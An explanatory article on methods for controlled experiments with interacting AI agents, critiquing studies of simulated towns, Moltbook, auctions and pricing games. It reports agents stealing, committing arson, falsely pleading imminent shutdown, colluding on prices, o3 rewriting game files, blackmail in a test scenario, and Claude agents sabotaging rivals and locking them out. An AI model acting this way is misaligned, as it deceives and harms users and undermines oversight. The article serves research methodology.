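# Designing controlled experiments with interacting AI agents

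## What these studies look for, and what an uncontrolled run leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, observes the result and chooses again. Since about 2023, researchers have put groups of these agents together in simulated towns, markets, games and online forums to see how they treat one another. The agents settle on common conventions, divide a resource or exhaust it, take sides, fix prices and sabotage each other's work. A controlled experiment with interacting agents is meant to show why a group behaved as it did, especially whether the behaviour came from contact between the agents or each agent would have shown it anyway.

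The answer affects how a company can respond. If the cause is a bad instruction, the company can rewrite it in an afternoon. If the cause is a tendency the model learned in training, the model needs more training. If the problem arises only when agents interact, no test of a single agent will find it.

### The parts of a study

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model plus a harness, the code around the model that writes its prompts, calls its tools and tracks its state. Experiments with groups of agents need a few more distinctions. The base model is the trained language model that produces an agent's outputs, such as a named version of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A model family is the set of base models from one developer that share training data, methods or ancestry. The agent is the base model with its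 instructions, memory and tools, acting over several steps. Its instructions usually include a persona, a character, background or role such as "risk researcher".

A group's harness is the software around all its agents, which determines when each agent acts, what each agent sees and what goes into the log. A run is one complete, independent execution of the experiment with one group. A group's composition is the list of base models in it. A group is uniform if all its agents share one base model and mixed otherwise.

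Any of these parts can produce a striking result, so it matters whether a researcher has only watched or has also intervened. Suppose thefts in a simulated town rise after a week of fires. A researcher who only watched can report that order of events, but to learn whether the fires led to the thefts, they have to run the same town again with the fires prevented, or with fires that no agent lit, and compare the number of thefts.

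### Emergence AI's five towns

In spring 2026 Emergence AI, an enterprise AI start-up, ran five copies of a simulated town for up to 15 days each. The ten agents in each town could visit more than 40 places, including a library, a town hall and a police station. They also had more than 120 tools, which are actions the software lets a model call. These included walking, voting, publishing, paying, hugging, punching, stealing and arson. Each agent had an energy level that kept falling. Recharging cost credits, which agents earned by pitching their achievements to their neighbours, who voted on the grants. An agent at zero energy died, meaning it took no further turns. All five towns had the same map, ten personas and rules against theft, violence and arson, but the base model differed from town to town.

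The figures in this table come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the report on the company's website.

| Town | Base model | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 |
| Gemini | Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 |
| Grok | Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | none; all dead within about four days |
| GPT | GPT-5 Mini | 2 | none; all dead within seven days |
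| Mixed | all four | 352 | 3 of 10 |

The press used the results to rank the models. Angelo's (2026) Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, contrasted Claude's good conduct with Grok's 180 crimes and extinction within four days. Emergence AI had said it was making no causal claim about the underlying models. In Emergence AI's technical paper, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) repeat this disclaimer among their limitations, but they also write that a high crime count under identical rules indicates a propensity "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions".

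Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" but gives no number. It published figures from one run per town, which it considered representative. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a reconstruction of the town from the released prompts and logs, because the original software is not public, and counts just one run per town. Either way, readers have to take the company's word that the broad pattern recurred, and they cannot see how much the figures of 683 and 183 varied between runs.

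The four base models were also unequal. None was its developer's flagship, but the Google, xAI and OpenAI models were light variants (Flash, Fast and Mini), while Anthropic's Sonnet was the middle of its range. The Grok model was also a version that answers without first reasoning in writing. Akkil and colleagues warn that flagship models might behave differently. They describe the four as matched by cost tier, though Sonnet seems less closely matched than the others.

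The crime counts are also less reliable than they appear. The paper's agent-by-agent breakdown of the mixed town adds up to 237 crimes, but Emergence AI's report has 352, and the company does not explain the difference. Crimes also don't cover everything a reader might mean by safety. The paper has a separate indicator for lying, which the researchers checked against the ledger of credits. The Claude town had the most confirmed cases, with 18 messages in which an agent pleaded that it had no credits and would soon shut down, although the ledger showed that it had some.

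Emergence AI changed the base model and kept the map, personas and rules the same, so comparing the four uniform towns is a kind of intervention. A gap as wide as 0 against 683, if it recurred as the company says, is good evidence that the choice of base model mattered in this setting. It doesn't show which property of the model mattered, because changing the model also changes its tendencies, competence, readiness to play an assigned role and training text. Here the sampling settings differed too, since every model ran on its developer's defaults.

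### The thefts in the mixed town

In its boldest claim, Emergence AI reports that Claude agents that had been peaceful among themselves took up intimidation and theft when they shared a town with the other three families. This suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, which the paper calls normative drift.

The claim is much broader than the events behind it. Two Claude agents, Kade and Lovely, lived in the mixed town. Lovely committed no crimes, and Kade committed three out of 4,122 actions. All three occurred on or after day 10, in a single quarrel with Flora, a Gemini agent that had burned down Kade's home and the public library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and then stole from Flora twice.

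That is weak evidence for a change in norms. Only one of the twelve Claude agents across both towns offended. Even if an agent's company made no difference, there would be a one-in-six chance that the single offender was one of the two in the mixed town. Kade also had more than twice as many chances to offend there as in the Claude town, where it took only 1,826 actions. And the thefts look like retaliation, because Kade robbed only the arsonist, while an agent that had picked up its neighbours' habits might be expected to rob bystanders too. Nobody burned a home in the Claude town, so nobody knows how Claude agents there would have treated a Claude arsonist. Another agent's conduct may well have caused the thefts, but the logs that Akkil and colleagues describe can be explained without assuming that Kade learned to steal from its neighbours.

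A larger shift in the same data got less attention, with Grok agents breaking the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the Grok town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a law-abiding majority restrained them, but a page later they describe the Claude pair in the mixed town as living among a "high-violation majority". The first description is closer to the truth, because two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the breakdown.

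However, the difference in Grok's figures could also come from the personas it played. The Grok town's rate averages over all ten personas, but in the mixed town Grok played only three: a scientist, an engineer and an intelligence specialist. Gemini played the persona with orders to stir up conflict. A rotation design, in which each base model plays each persona in turn, would have separated the effect of the personas from the effect of sharing a town with other models.

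### Eight explanations for one pattern

Any behavior of a group of agents has at least eight possible explanations, and several can be true at once. The towns include an example of each.

Agents that share a base model or similar training may have a tendency in common before they meet, which is called a shared disposition. In the Claude town, the agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. Discussion may have produced this consensus, but ten copies of one model might well agree without any contact. To find out, a researcher can run an isolated baseline, in which the same agents vote without contact and the researcher pools their answers. Obedience is unlikely to explain the pattern, because the prompt told every agent not to vote for everything.

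Obedience to instructions explains a great deal of the other behavior in the towns. The company's report lists a "conflict mediator" among the roles, but the persona for that role, Anchor, tells the agent to "manufacture productive conflict" and names physical confrontations among the means. When Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their rebuilt town with ten agents on a later Grok model, Anchor committed 827 of 917 crimes in one study and 233 of 272 in another. The general prompt also encouraged conflict. It gave every agent a need called Influence and listed punching and intimidating among the ways to replenish it, though it added directly afterwards that violence is criminal. The description of the arson tool reserved it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model could take as a prohibition or as a cue to use it.

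Agents can also be following instructions when they behave peacefully. Akkil and colleagues write that agents in the Claude town "spontaneously" passed a dozen measures on the first day, and the first they list is a tax on inaction. Flora, the agent that proposed the tax, had a persona that included a call for an economy in which "doing nothing is expensive".

All five towns received these texts, so the texts alone cannot explain why the towns differed. The towns could have differed because some base models follow such texts more literally than others. Persona is not a full explanation either. Anchor ran on Gemini in the mixed town and committed only three crimes, while Flora and Mira, on the same base model, committed more than a hundred each.

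Recall is behaviour that copies what a model learned in training about a known experiment. Smallville, Stanford's town of 25 language-model agents, became famous in 2023, and a year later Project Sid placed agents in a Minecraft world, where they adopted taxation and religion. Text about both was very probably in the training data of all four base models. An agent placed in a small town with a constitution and a town hall may therefore repeat behaviour described in that text, and the inaction tax may be an example. The prompt also included the name of each agent's base model, so a Grok agent could in principle imitate descriptions of Grok on the web. Emergence AI did not vary the setting or hide the model names to test for these effects.

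Some results are artefacts of the harness, meaning that they come from software rules unrelated to the question being studied. The headline about the Grok town mentions the crimes and the extinction together, which implies a link between them. But punches could not kill anyone. Agents died when their energy ran out or when the others voted them out, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues, after examining the original logs, conclude that the deaths there appear to be energy deaths. Theft could in principle leave a victim without the credits needed to recharge, but in both the original logs and the rebuilt town, agents died with unspent credits because they had stopped recharging. In the first two pilot runs of the rebuilt town, every agent died this way or because it lacked credits. The researchers then added paid work shifts, and later an automatic recharge for any agent with credits left. Survival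 in such a town depends heavily on settings like these.

GPT-5 Mini's town shows that differences in capability can affect crime counts. It had two crimes in a week, which made it almost as orderly as Claude's town. But nobody voted, barely a fifth of the available tools were used by three or more agents, and every agent died after failing to take the actions needed to survive. Agents that do so little will commit few crimes. Competence may also explain some of the calm in Claude's town, since agents that manage their energy and credits well have less reason to fight over them.

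Chance can also make runs differ. Language models choose their words partly at random, and in a town where one punch leads to another, a small random difference on the first day can grow. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran their basic Grok town three times under identical rules, and crimes ranged from 0 to 33 and survivors from two to seven. With that much variation, a single run can't tell us much. Chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 0 and 683 crimes, but it could well explain Kade's three crimes.

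Hidden human steering means that people secretly write or direct what is presented as the agents' own behaviour. There is little reason to suspect it in the towns, because Emergence AI ran every agent itself. The closest thing to an open channel was the town billboard, where Emergence AI reports that Mira posted to test whether the posts could influence the human operators. If an operator had answered, later posts would have been partly that person's work, but the company mentions no answer. Steering is a serious problem in less closed settings, as the Moltbook case below shows.

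Once the researcher has dealt with all of these, a true interaction effect remains, which is the part of the group's behaviour caused by the agents' influence on one another. The first evening in the Grok town seems to show one, because each step answers the one before it. Blackbox punched Anchor, and Anchor punched back within the minute. A little over an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and then stole from Anchor, who responded with a threat. But Anchor had instructions to seek confrontation and Blackbox had instructions to "take what you can", so some of this conflict might have happened anyway, though perhaps with different targets. The interaction effect is the difference between what happened this evening and what would have happened if nobody had thrown the first punch.

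### People behind the accounts: Moltbook

Moltbook is a Reddit-style forum reserved for AI agents. It opened in late January 2026, and within days its agents appeared to have founded a religion around crustaceans, claimed consciousness, written manifestos against humanity and begun to invent a secret language. Many observers took this for unplanned social behaviour.

The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the forum's 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. Wiz also found that the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI, Fortune (2026) reported. According to Euronews (2026), one of the most viral posts, a manifesto promising the end of the age of humans, came from a man who later said he had thought it would be funny to role-play as a language model.

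Anecdotes don't show what proportion of the forum's accounts were influenced by humans. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate this from the timing of posts. Most agents on the forum ran on OpenClaw, software that has an agent check the forum at set intervals of four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, and an owner who tells it to post disrupts that pattern. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by their mean. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the coefficient is 0.25. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced.

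Li classified 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral themes to the first account that posted each. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. The consciousness claims, the religion and the promotion of cryptocurrency began with irregular accounts. A fourth theme, the agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the platform's instruction file, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with. Four accounts, probably under one operator, wrote about a third of all the comments in the data at that point.

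The percentages are less certain than the general finding. Li had no set of posts whose true origin was known, and 82 per cent of accounts had posted too seldom to classify. An autonomous agent can also post irregularly because someone closes the laptop it runs on at night. A second signal, promotional or task-like wording, was unrelated to the timing, so support for the timing method depends on one natural experiment. Early in February the forum went offline and reset every agent's login. Li reports that irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those posting in the first six hours after the restart and takes this as proof that human-run accounts came back first. Elsewhere in the paper, Li contradicts this account of who had to log in again, writing that autonomous agents resumed before human operators because they needed no reconfiguration.

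Timing also doesn't reveal a deeper form of steering, because an agent that posts exactly every four hours still follows a personality file that its owner wrote. *When Agents Talk* (2026) concludes for this reason that Moltbook agents are not fully autonomous, and likens them to programmable personas. It also found people bypassing the forum's agent verification to run spam campaigns. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026) interviewed owners about how they had set up their agents and whether they had since changed how they guide them, which an outsider can't learn from the posts alone.

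*Form Without Function* (2026) comes closest to an intervention. It compares agents' behaviour before and after changes in Moltbook's instructions to them. Posting volume, comment rates, spam and upvoting changed with the instructions. The flattering tone, the uniform vocabulary and the sameness of the agents' identities persisted, which the paper attributes to the underlying models. Changing one factor and observing which behaviours change with it is the right approach, but a before-and-after comparison on a live site cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time.

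### One manipulation for each explanation

Researchers can test each explanation on the list in the same way, by making a change that should alter the result if the explanation is right. The table shows these changes for the towns. A single change may alter more than one thing. A larger model of the same family may differ in temperament as well as in skill, and rewriting a persona may also weaken the resemblance to a known experiment. Ruling out several explanations therefore requires several of these changes, made one at a time.

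| Explanation | Manipulation | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Shared disposition | Replace half of the ten Claude agents with equally capable agents from other families, in the same personas | The 98 per cent approval falls |
| Obedience to instructions | Give Anchor a neutral persona and drop punching from the list of ways to gain Influence | Most of the violence disappears |
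| Recall | Keep the rules but change the story, the place names and the vocabulary, and withhold the name of the base model | Laws and quarrels no longer follow the familiar script |
| Artefact of the harness | Recharge every agent with credits automatically | Agents in the Grok town survive, whatever crimes they commit |
| Difference in capability | Replace GPT-5 Mini with a larger GPT model | Agents stay alive, vote, and have time to offend |
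| Chance | Repeat the run with nothing changed | Crimes and deaths vary as much within a town as between towns |
| Hidden human steering | Run a closed copy in which no person can post or prompt after the start | The striking posts stop |
| Interaction effect | Cut the contact, or script one side of it: no arson by Flora, or a fire that no agent lit | Kade does not steal |

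## Tasks with measurable outcomes

Each manipulation in that table has a predicted change, and the researcher has to measure that change the same way in every run. Votes and deaths are easy to count, but laws that follow a familiar script are harder because someone has to decide which laws qualify. A structured task has fixed actions, rules and an end point, so researchers can make most of these decisions before the first run, and a program can score the result without interpreting what the agents wrote.

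The designer of a task with measurable outcomes has to specify the actions open to each agent, the information each agent has, the payoff or correct answer, the end point and the scoring rule. In a public goods game, for example, four agents each receive ten coins a round and choose how many to put into a common pot. The program doubles the pot and divides it equally. Each agent sees the total but not who gave what, the game ends after ten rounds, and the score is the average contribution. Each coin in the pot earns the group two coins but returns only half a coin to its giver, so an agent that maximises its own coins gives nothing. A small change to any part of the design can change what the game measures. For instance, if agents can see who gave what, they can reward or punish one another.

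The amount an agent contributes is an outcome, like profit in a market or whether a team solved a problem. The number of messages sent or turns taken is a process measure, which describes how the agents reached the outcome. "Cooperative" and "deceptive" are judged labels, which a person or another model assigns after reading the transcript.

Measuring only coordination can be misleading, because a team can score high on coordination and still do badly at the task. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) had teams of agents build structures together in Minecraft and scored both the buildings and the teamwork. A language model judged the teamwork from the agents' messages and plans. Of the five models tested, Llama 3.1 70B had the highest coordination score, 75 out of 100, and the lowest task score, 0.21.

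### Loose labels

A label is loose when nobody can say in advance what behavior would not qualify. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the danger of loose labels with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, which became famous as evidence that she could combine words into new meanings. But the researchers had not worked out how often an ape signing more or less at random would produce an apt pair. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded and counted everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without noticing.

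Summerfield and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute see the same weakness in research on AI scheming. One study of models playing chess against a strong engine counted unexpected moves as "hacks" because the agent might be trying to confuse the engine. Bad moves fit that definition equally well. The study had better evidence that OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in the game files in 74 per cent of games, because the log shows whether a model attempted to overwrite a file.

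Loosely defined labels are a particular problem in experiments on contact between agents, because agents that can talk to each other will mention each other more often. A judge may mistake those mentions for coordination even if the agents' actions haven't changed.

### Sellers in a double auction

In a continuous double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asks, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets or exceeds an ask. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo et al., 2025) used one to find out when sellers collude. Five buyers and five sellers, all language-model agents, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost the seller $80 and was worth $100 to the buyer. Each agent could post one price per round and trade at most one lot. A program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set the price halfway between them, so a bid of $94 and an ask of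 $92 gave a trade at $93. All the agents saw the current bids and asks and the past trades.

The researchers varied three factors. Sellers could send one message per round to the other sellers in ten sessions and could not in another ten. The sellers all ran on GPT-4.1, all ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or were split three to two between the models. In the third experiment, some sellers received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if their margins were poor, some received a warning that an overseer was reading their messages, and some received both.

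Agrawal and colleagues defined collusion as open or tacit coordination together with prices above the competitive level, which they set at $90. The table gives their results with 95 per cent confidence intervals. The sellers ran on GPT-4.1 unless the row lists another model, and the first row is also the baseline for the pressure experiment.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
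|---|---|---|
| Messages allowed | $90.52 (88.06 to 92.87) | $451 (381 to 521) |
| No messages | $87.71 (86.18 to 89.69) | $613 (385 to 919) |
| GPT-4.1 sellers, both kinds of buyer | $91.44 (89.57 to 93.22) | $603 (474 to 746) |
| Mixed sellers, both kinds of buyer | $89.37 (87.82 to 90.97) | $638 (452 to 812) |
| Claude sellers, both kinds of buyer | $88.63 (86.33 to 90.97) | $536 (463 to 613) |
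| Overseer | $86.24 (85.15 to 87.30) | $365 (258 to 481) |
| Chief executive's message | $96.26 (95.84 to 96.60) | $378 (200 to 593) |
| Both | $96.16 (95.65 to 96.55) | $450 (326 to 579) |

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that sellers collude more when they can talk. An AI judge gave the talking sellers higher scores for coordination, and their asks stayed above $90 and grew more alike over time. Their trades are weaker evidence, because the average price of $90.52 is barely above the competitive level and its interval extends below that level. The talking sellers also earned less in total than the silent sellers, though the intervals overlap. The profit on a lot is its price minus $80, so the figures imply that the talking sellers sold roughly 43 lots out of a possible 150, against about 79 for the silent sellers. The talking sellers seem to have held out for prices that buyers refused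 to pay.

Agrawal and colleagues point out that more collusion often went with less profit. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) repeats their finding that sellers "colluded much more" when they could message each other, but leaves out the prices and profits.

The $90 benchmark also doesn't reliably separate collusion from hard bargaining by sellers who each act alone. With five lots on offer at a cost of $80 and five buyers willing to pay $100, any price between the two clears the market, and $90 is just the price that splits the gain equally. A sixth seller would have made collusion easier to detect, because six sellers competing for five buyers should push the price down towards $80.

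Prices were highest when sellers received the chief executive's message, which told them that management was tracking the average price of their closed trades. Agrawal and colleagues raise the possibility that sellers were simply obeying the message, in which case each would hold out for a high price whatever the others did. The overseer condition also combined two changes, either of which could have lowered prices. Sellers got a warning, and the program cut their messages to five characters if the overseer ever gave them its top score for collusion.

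The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated coordination from 1 to 4 using each seller's private reasoning but not the messages. Leaving out the messages was sensible, but it could not make the judge blind to the condition, because a seller that had just read "let's hold firm" from a rival would naturally refer to it in its own notes. The label was also broad. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a seller that tacitly colludes by lowering its ask by one cent in a stalled market to signal a wish to cooperate, but a seller trying to undercut its rivals would do the same.

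As a check, the judge rated 500 rounds ten times each. The ratings agreed almost perfectly, at 0.948 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. The judge is therefore consistent, but it could still be making the same mistake every time, such as mistaking patience for collusion. Its ratings were not compared with a person's, which could have revealed such an error.

### What a price leaves open

Many studies of pricing agents report an index that places the agents between competition and monopoly:

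index = (price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price)

*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) uses a pricing game in which the competitive price is $1.473 and the monopoly price is $1.925. A distilled DeepSeek model told to maximise profit charged $1.669 on average, or 0.43 on the index, which runs from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price. When also told to avoid collusion, it charged $1.900, or 0.94, but a similar index for profit fell from 0.44 to 0.19. The added instruction therefore increased collusion as measured by price but reduced it as measured by profit. The paper treats this as irrational behaviour, and the disagreement between the two measures is a good reason to report both.

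Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs also converge on one price when they compete fully. In a pricing game in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents that could not message each other matched prices to the penny through a public listings board, and Anthropic calls this collusion. Distinguishing collusion from competition also requires comparing the price with the competitive level. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) considers both whether prices match and how high they are. Two patient agents, which gave weight to future profits, settled about 22 per cent above the competitive price. When a patient agent faced one that considered only current profits, the margin was about 10 per cent.

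Tran and Yu (2026) argue in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that even a high price with a high profit does not establish collusion. Economists define a cartel by its enforcement, meaning that members keep prices high because the others would punish anyone who undercut them. Agents that charge high prices out of habit, or because they have misread the market, get the same index value without any enforcement.

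Tran and Yu therefore tested how a seller responds when its rival cheats. They copied a running market, including every agent's history and the random numbers still to come, and forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10 per cent. The response is the fraction of that cut the other seller matches. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also moves to 1.63 has a response of 1. A seller that maximises its immediate profit would match about 0.36 of the cut in this case, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

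Tran and Yu then used reinforcement learning to train two kinds of agent from the same small Qwen model, one against a rival that copied its last price and the other against a rival that kept undercutting it. When each kind was paired with a copy of itself, both pairs charged about twice their costs and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so prices and profits alone could not distinguish them. Tran and Yu then forced one agent in each pair to cut its price. In the first pair, the other agent did not respond, and the agent that cut its price gained. In the second, the other agent matched the cut in full, and the agent that cut its price lost money. This enforcement of the high price appeared in only four of nine training runs, and it failed against very small cuts.

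What the agents wrote did not reliably indicate how they behaved. Among the pricing agents that Tran and Yu prompted without further training, GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46 per cent of its responses and did retaliate, while open-weight models mentioned them in up to 16 per cent and never retaliated. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) found a related gap across nine models. The most collusive model openly reported its cooperative intent, but the model whose written reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions also charged more than the competitive price.

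### A fight built into the task

Anthropic's report also describes an experiment that measures how a conflict ends. Three instances of the same Claude model were told to rewrite a Python program on a shared server, each in a different language. None knew at the start that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times for each model.

All the agents quickly assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other's work. They disabled accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly killed rivals' processes, and planted code disguised as another agent's.

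Anthropic sorted the endings into four categories. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out, for example by revoking their access. In a settlement by passivity, all but one agent refused to continue. In a truce, all of them agreed to a resolution. The remaining episodes never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

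None of these percentages is a rate in ordinary use, because the experiment was designed to make a conflict certain. How often agents lock each other out in practice depends on how often they meet with incompatible orders and what they do then. If, for illustration, one deployment in 10,000 created such a conflict and half of those conflicts ended by force, the rate would be one in 20,000. Anthropic writes that behaviour in real deployment inspired the scenario, so something of the kind does happen, but the report doesn't give its frequency. Running another thousand episodes would estimate more precisely how often conflicts end by force, but wouldn't show how often they arise. The share that end by force could also differ in practice, since deployed agents may have fewer permissions or a person who answers when they ask for help.

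Summerfield and colleagues raise a similar objection to a scenario in which a model blackmailed an employee. The designers had closed off other ways to reach the goal, so the result was evidence that the model could behave this way but little evidence of how often it would. A provoked conflict is more useful for comparing models than for estimating such rates. Every model in Anthropic's experiment faced the same conflict, and the gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.6 is large enough to matter.

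The ranking depends on what counts as the outcome. In some episodes with Mythos models, one agent locked the others out but later reversed the lockout, and the episode ended in a truce. These models would look worse if the measure were whether anyone was ever locked out, and a company whose server the agents fought on might prefer that measure. Some truces were also poor results for the users. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and in one of them the Rust agent looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would favour Rust. The losers then abandoned their users' instructions.

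### AI judges and open-ended talk

When a research question is about the conversation itself, a label may be the only measure available. In *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?*, El Kandoussi (2026) asked whether agents in a group take on different roles when nobody assigns any. In most of the 208 runs, the agents discussed how to build a food delivery app with €50,000 and three months. The standard prompt gave each agent only a nickname and the names of the others.

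The plans could not be checked against a correct answer, so El Kandoussi counted messages by type. A message counted as leading if it assigned a task to another named agent, as technical if it named at least two specific technologies, and as agreement if it contained both an agent's name and an expression of agreement. El Kandoussi developed these definitions on about 35 pilot runs, froze them, and left the pilot data out of the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then coded all 13,786 messages separately, and a label counted only if both applied it.

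The raw percentage of messages on which two judges agree can mislead, because two judges who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Po is the observed share of agreement and Pe the share that chance would produce, then

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Suppose two judges each label 20 of 100 messages as leading, and 12 messages get that label from both. The judges agree on those 12 and on the 72 that neither labelled, so the observed agreement, Po, is 0.84. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* explains that the agreement expected by chance, Pe, is found by multiplying the two judges' rates for each category and adding the products, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Kappa is then (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, so the judges achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

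Correcting for chance agreement matters most for rare labels. If two judges each apply a label to only five of 100 messages and never choose the same one, they still agree on the other 90. Chance alone would produce 90.5 per cent agreement, so kappa is slightly below zero.

El Kandoussi's two judges had a mean kappa of 0.78, ranging from 0.70 for agreement to 0.94 for short, empty replies. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial" and higher values are "excellent". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently observers classify shoulder injuries, uses the same bands but describes them as arbitrary.

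Two judges can share a mistake, so El Kandoussi also had a person code 609 randomly chosen messages. This exposed an error in a sixth label. In most groups, one agent ran on a discontinued model and returned only error notices, and the label recorded whether the others noticed its absence or took over its work. The AI coding had also applied the label to messages that merely addressed everyone by name. After El Kandoussi filtered these out, the mean kappa between the person and Gemini was 0.73, with 0.93 for short replies but only 0.56 for comments about the conversation itself. These are good figures for this kind of work, but they come from a single annotator and from the same data that revealed the error.

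Labels with a respectable kappa can still lead to wrong conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses on the labels. Even with the best models they tried, about 31 per cent of the conclusions were wrong, mostly because the labels missed real effects. A researcher who wanted a false discovery could get a significant result for 94 per cent of the hypotheses with no real effect by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. Newer models may do better, but Baumann and colleagues found that even very accurate models could lead to wrong conclusions, especially when an effect was close to the threshold of significance. They recommend fixing the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. They also found that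 100 human labels alone protected against false discoveries better than a much larger set of AI labels.

El Kandoussi checked that the main results held when a label counted if either judge applied it, but the label definitions are a larger problem. When each agent worked alone, only 4.2 per cent of its messages earned any of the five main labels, against 64.3 per cent in a group. El Kandoussi takes this as confirmation that the roles emerge from interaction. However, a message can count as leading or agreement only if it names another agent, so those two labels had to fall to zero when an agent worked alone, whatever the agents were like. Short acknowledgements and comments on the conversation were also unlikely without a conversation.

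The technical label is the informative one because an agent working alone can also name technologies. The share of messages with this label fell from 39 per cent to 4 per cent in the group setting, so working in a group changed what the agents wrote. El Kandoussi did not score the plans, so we don't know whether the group setting improved them.

### Realism against measurability

Critics object that structured tasks are artificial. An agent that shares coins in a game may not share a server at work, and models often recognise classic games from their training data. The double auction has both problems. Agrawal and colleagues left the metal unnamed so that agents could not rely on real market prices. But their prompt named the type of auction and told sellers to plan using "prior research of game theory". A seller following this instruction might repeat what textbooks say about price wars.

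A common criticism of open-ended worlds is that they rarely produce a measurement that can distinguish between two explanations. For example, Kade's thefts in Emergence AI's mixed town are consistent with both retaliation and a habit picked up from the neighbours. In a structured version, a victim of theft could take coins from either the thief or a bystander, and the program would count how often it chose each.

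Structure makes it possible to test explanations of agents' behavior, but it isn't enough on its own. The double auction had fixed rules, a price and a profit, but its results could not be used to distinguish collusion from obedience to the chief executive. Tran and Yu's test worked because they started with two explanations, identified where the predictions differed, and designed the forced price cut to test that difference. They also had to be able to copy the market, which is much easier in a small game than in a town with 120 tools.

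Researchers can recover some realism by putting a scored task inside a richer setting. Anthropic did this by having groups of four agents choose between two options in hiring, investment or property. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private facts, which together favoured the right one. The agents talked freely and then voted, so researchers could score the outcome without reading the discussion. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, and groups of the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. Four agents voting at random would reach a correct majority in 31 per cent of episodes, since ties do not count as correct, so groups of the other models did about as well as chance or worse.

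*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) took the same approach to collusion. Its agents allocate software tickets, transfer patients between hospitals or schedule meetings. They discuss the problem in ordinary language, then each picks from a fixed list of actions. Because a program can score every combination of actions, it can calculate each agent's regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent got and the best it could have got given what the others did. If two agents have much less regret than the rest of the team, they have done well at the others' expense.

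Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the pair with one that had no such channel. The pair's advantage grew in 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence by itself because about half the models would show some increase by chance. An AI judge's collusion score for the messages rose by a point or more in only two models. When the agents were instructed to maximise their joint reward, both counts were 15. Agents sometimes planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A private channel gives agents more room to communicate as well as secrecy, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. To keep outcomes measurable, the experiment has each agent act only once, which leaves out memory and delayed consequences.

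Another compromise is to find a question in an open-ended simulation and test it in a controlled copy. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) recounts a case from Vending-Bench, a simulated business run by the company Andon Labs. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to rival agents and later wrote "my pricing coordination worked". The rivals might have raised their prices anyway. To find out, a researcher could restart the simulation from just before the proposal, block the message, and compare the rivals' prices with and without it.

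## Baselines that separate interaction from agents that think alike

Blocking the message in Vending-Bench would produce a baseline, a version of the experiment that shows how the agents behave with one element removed. Studies of groups depend heavily on baselines because agents with a shared disposition may behave alike even if they never interact.

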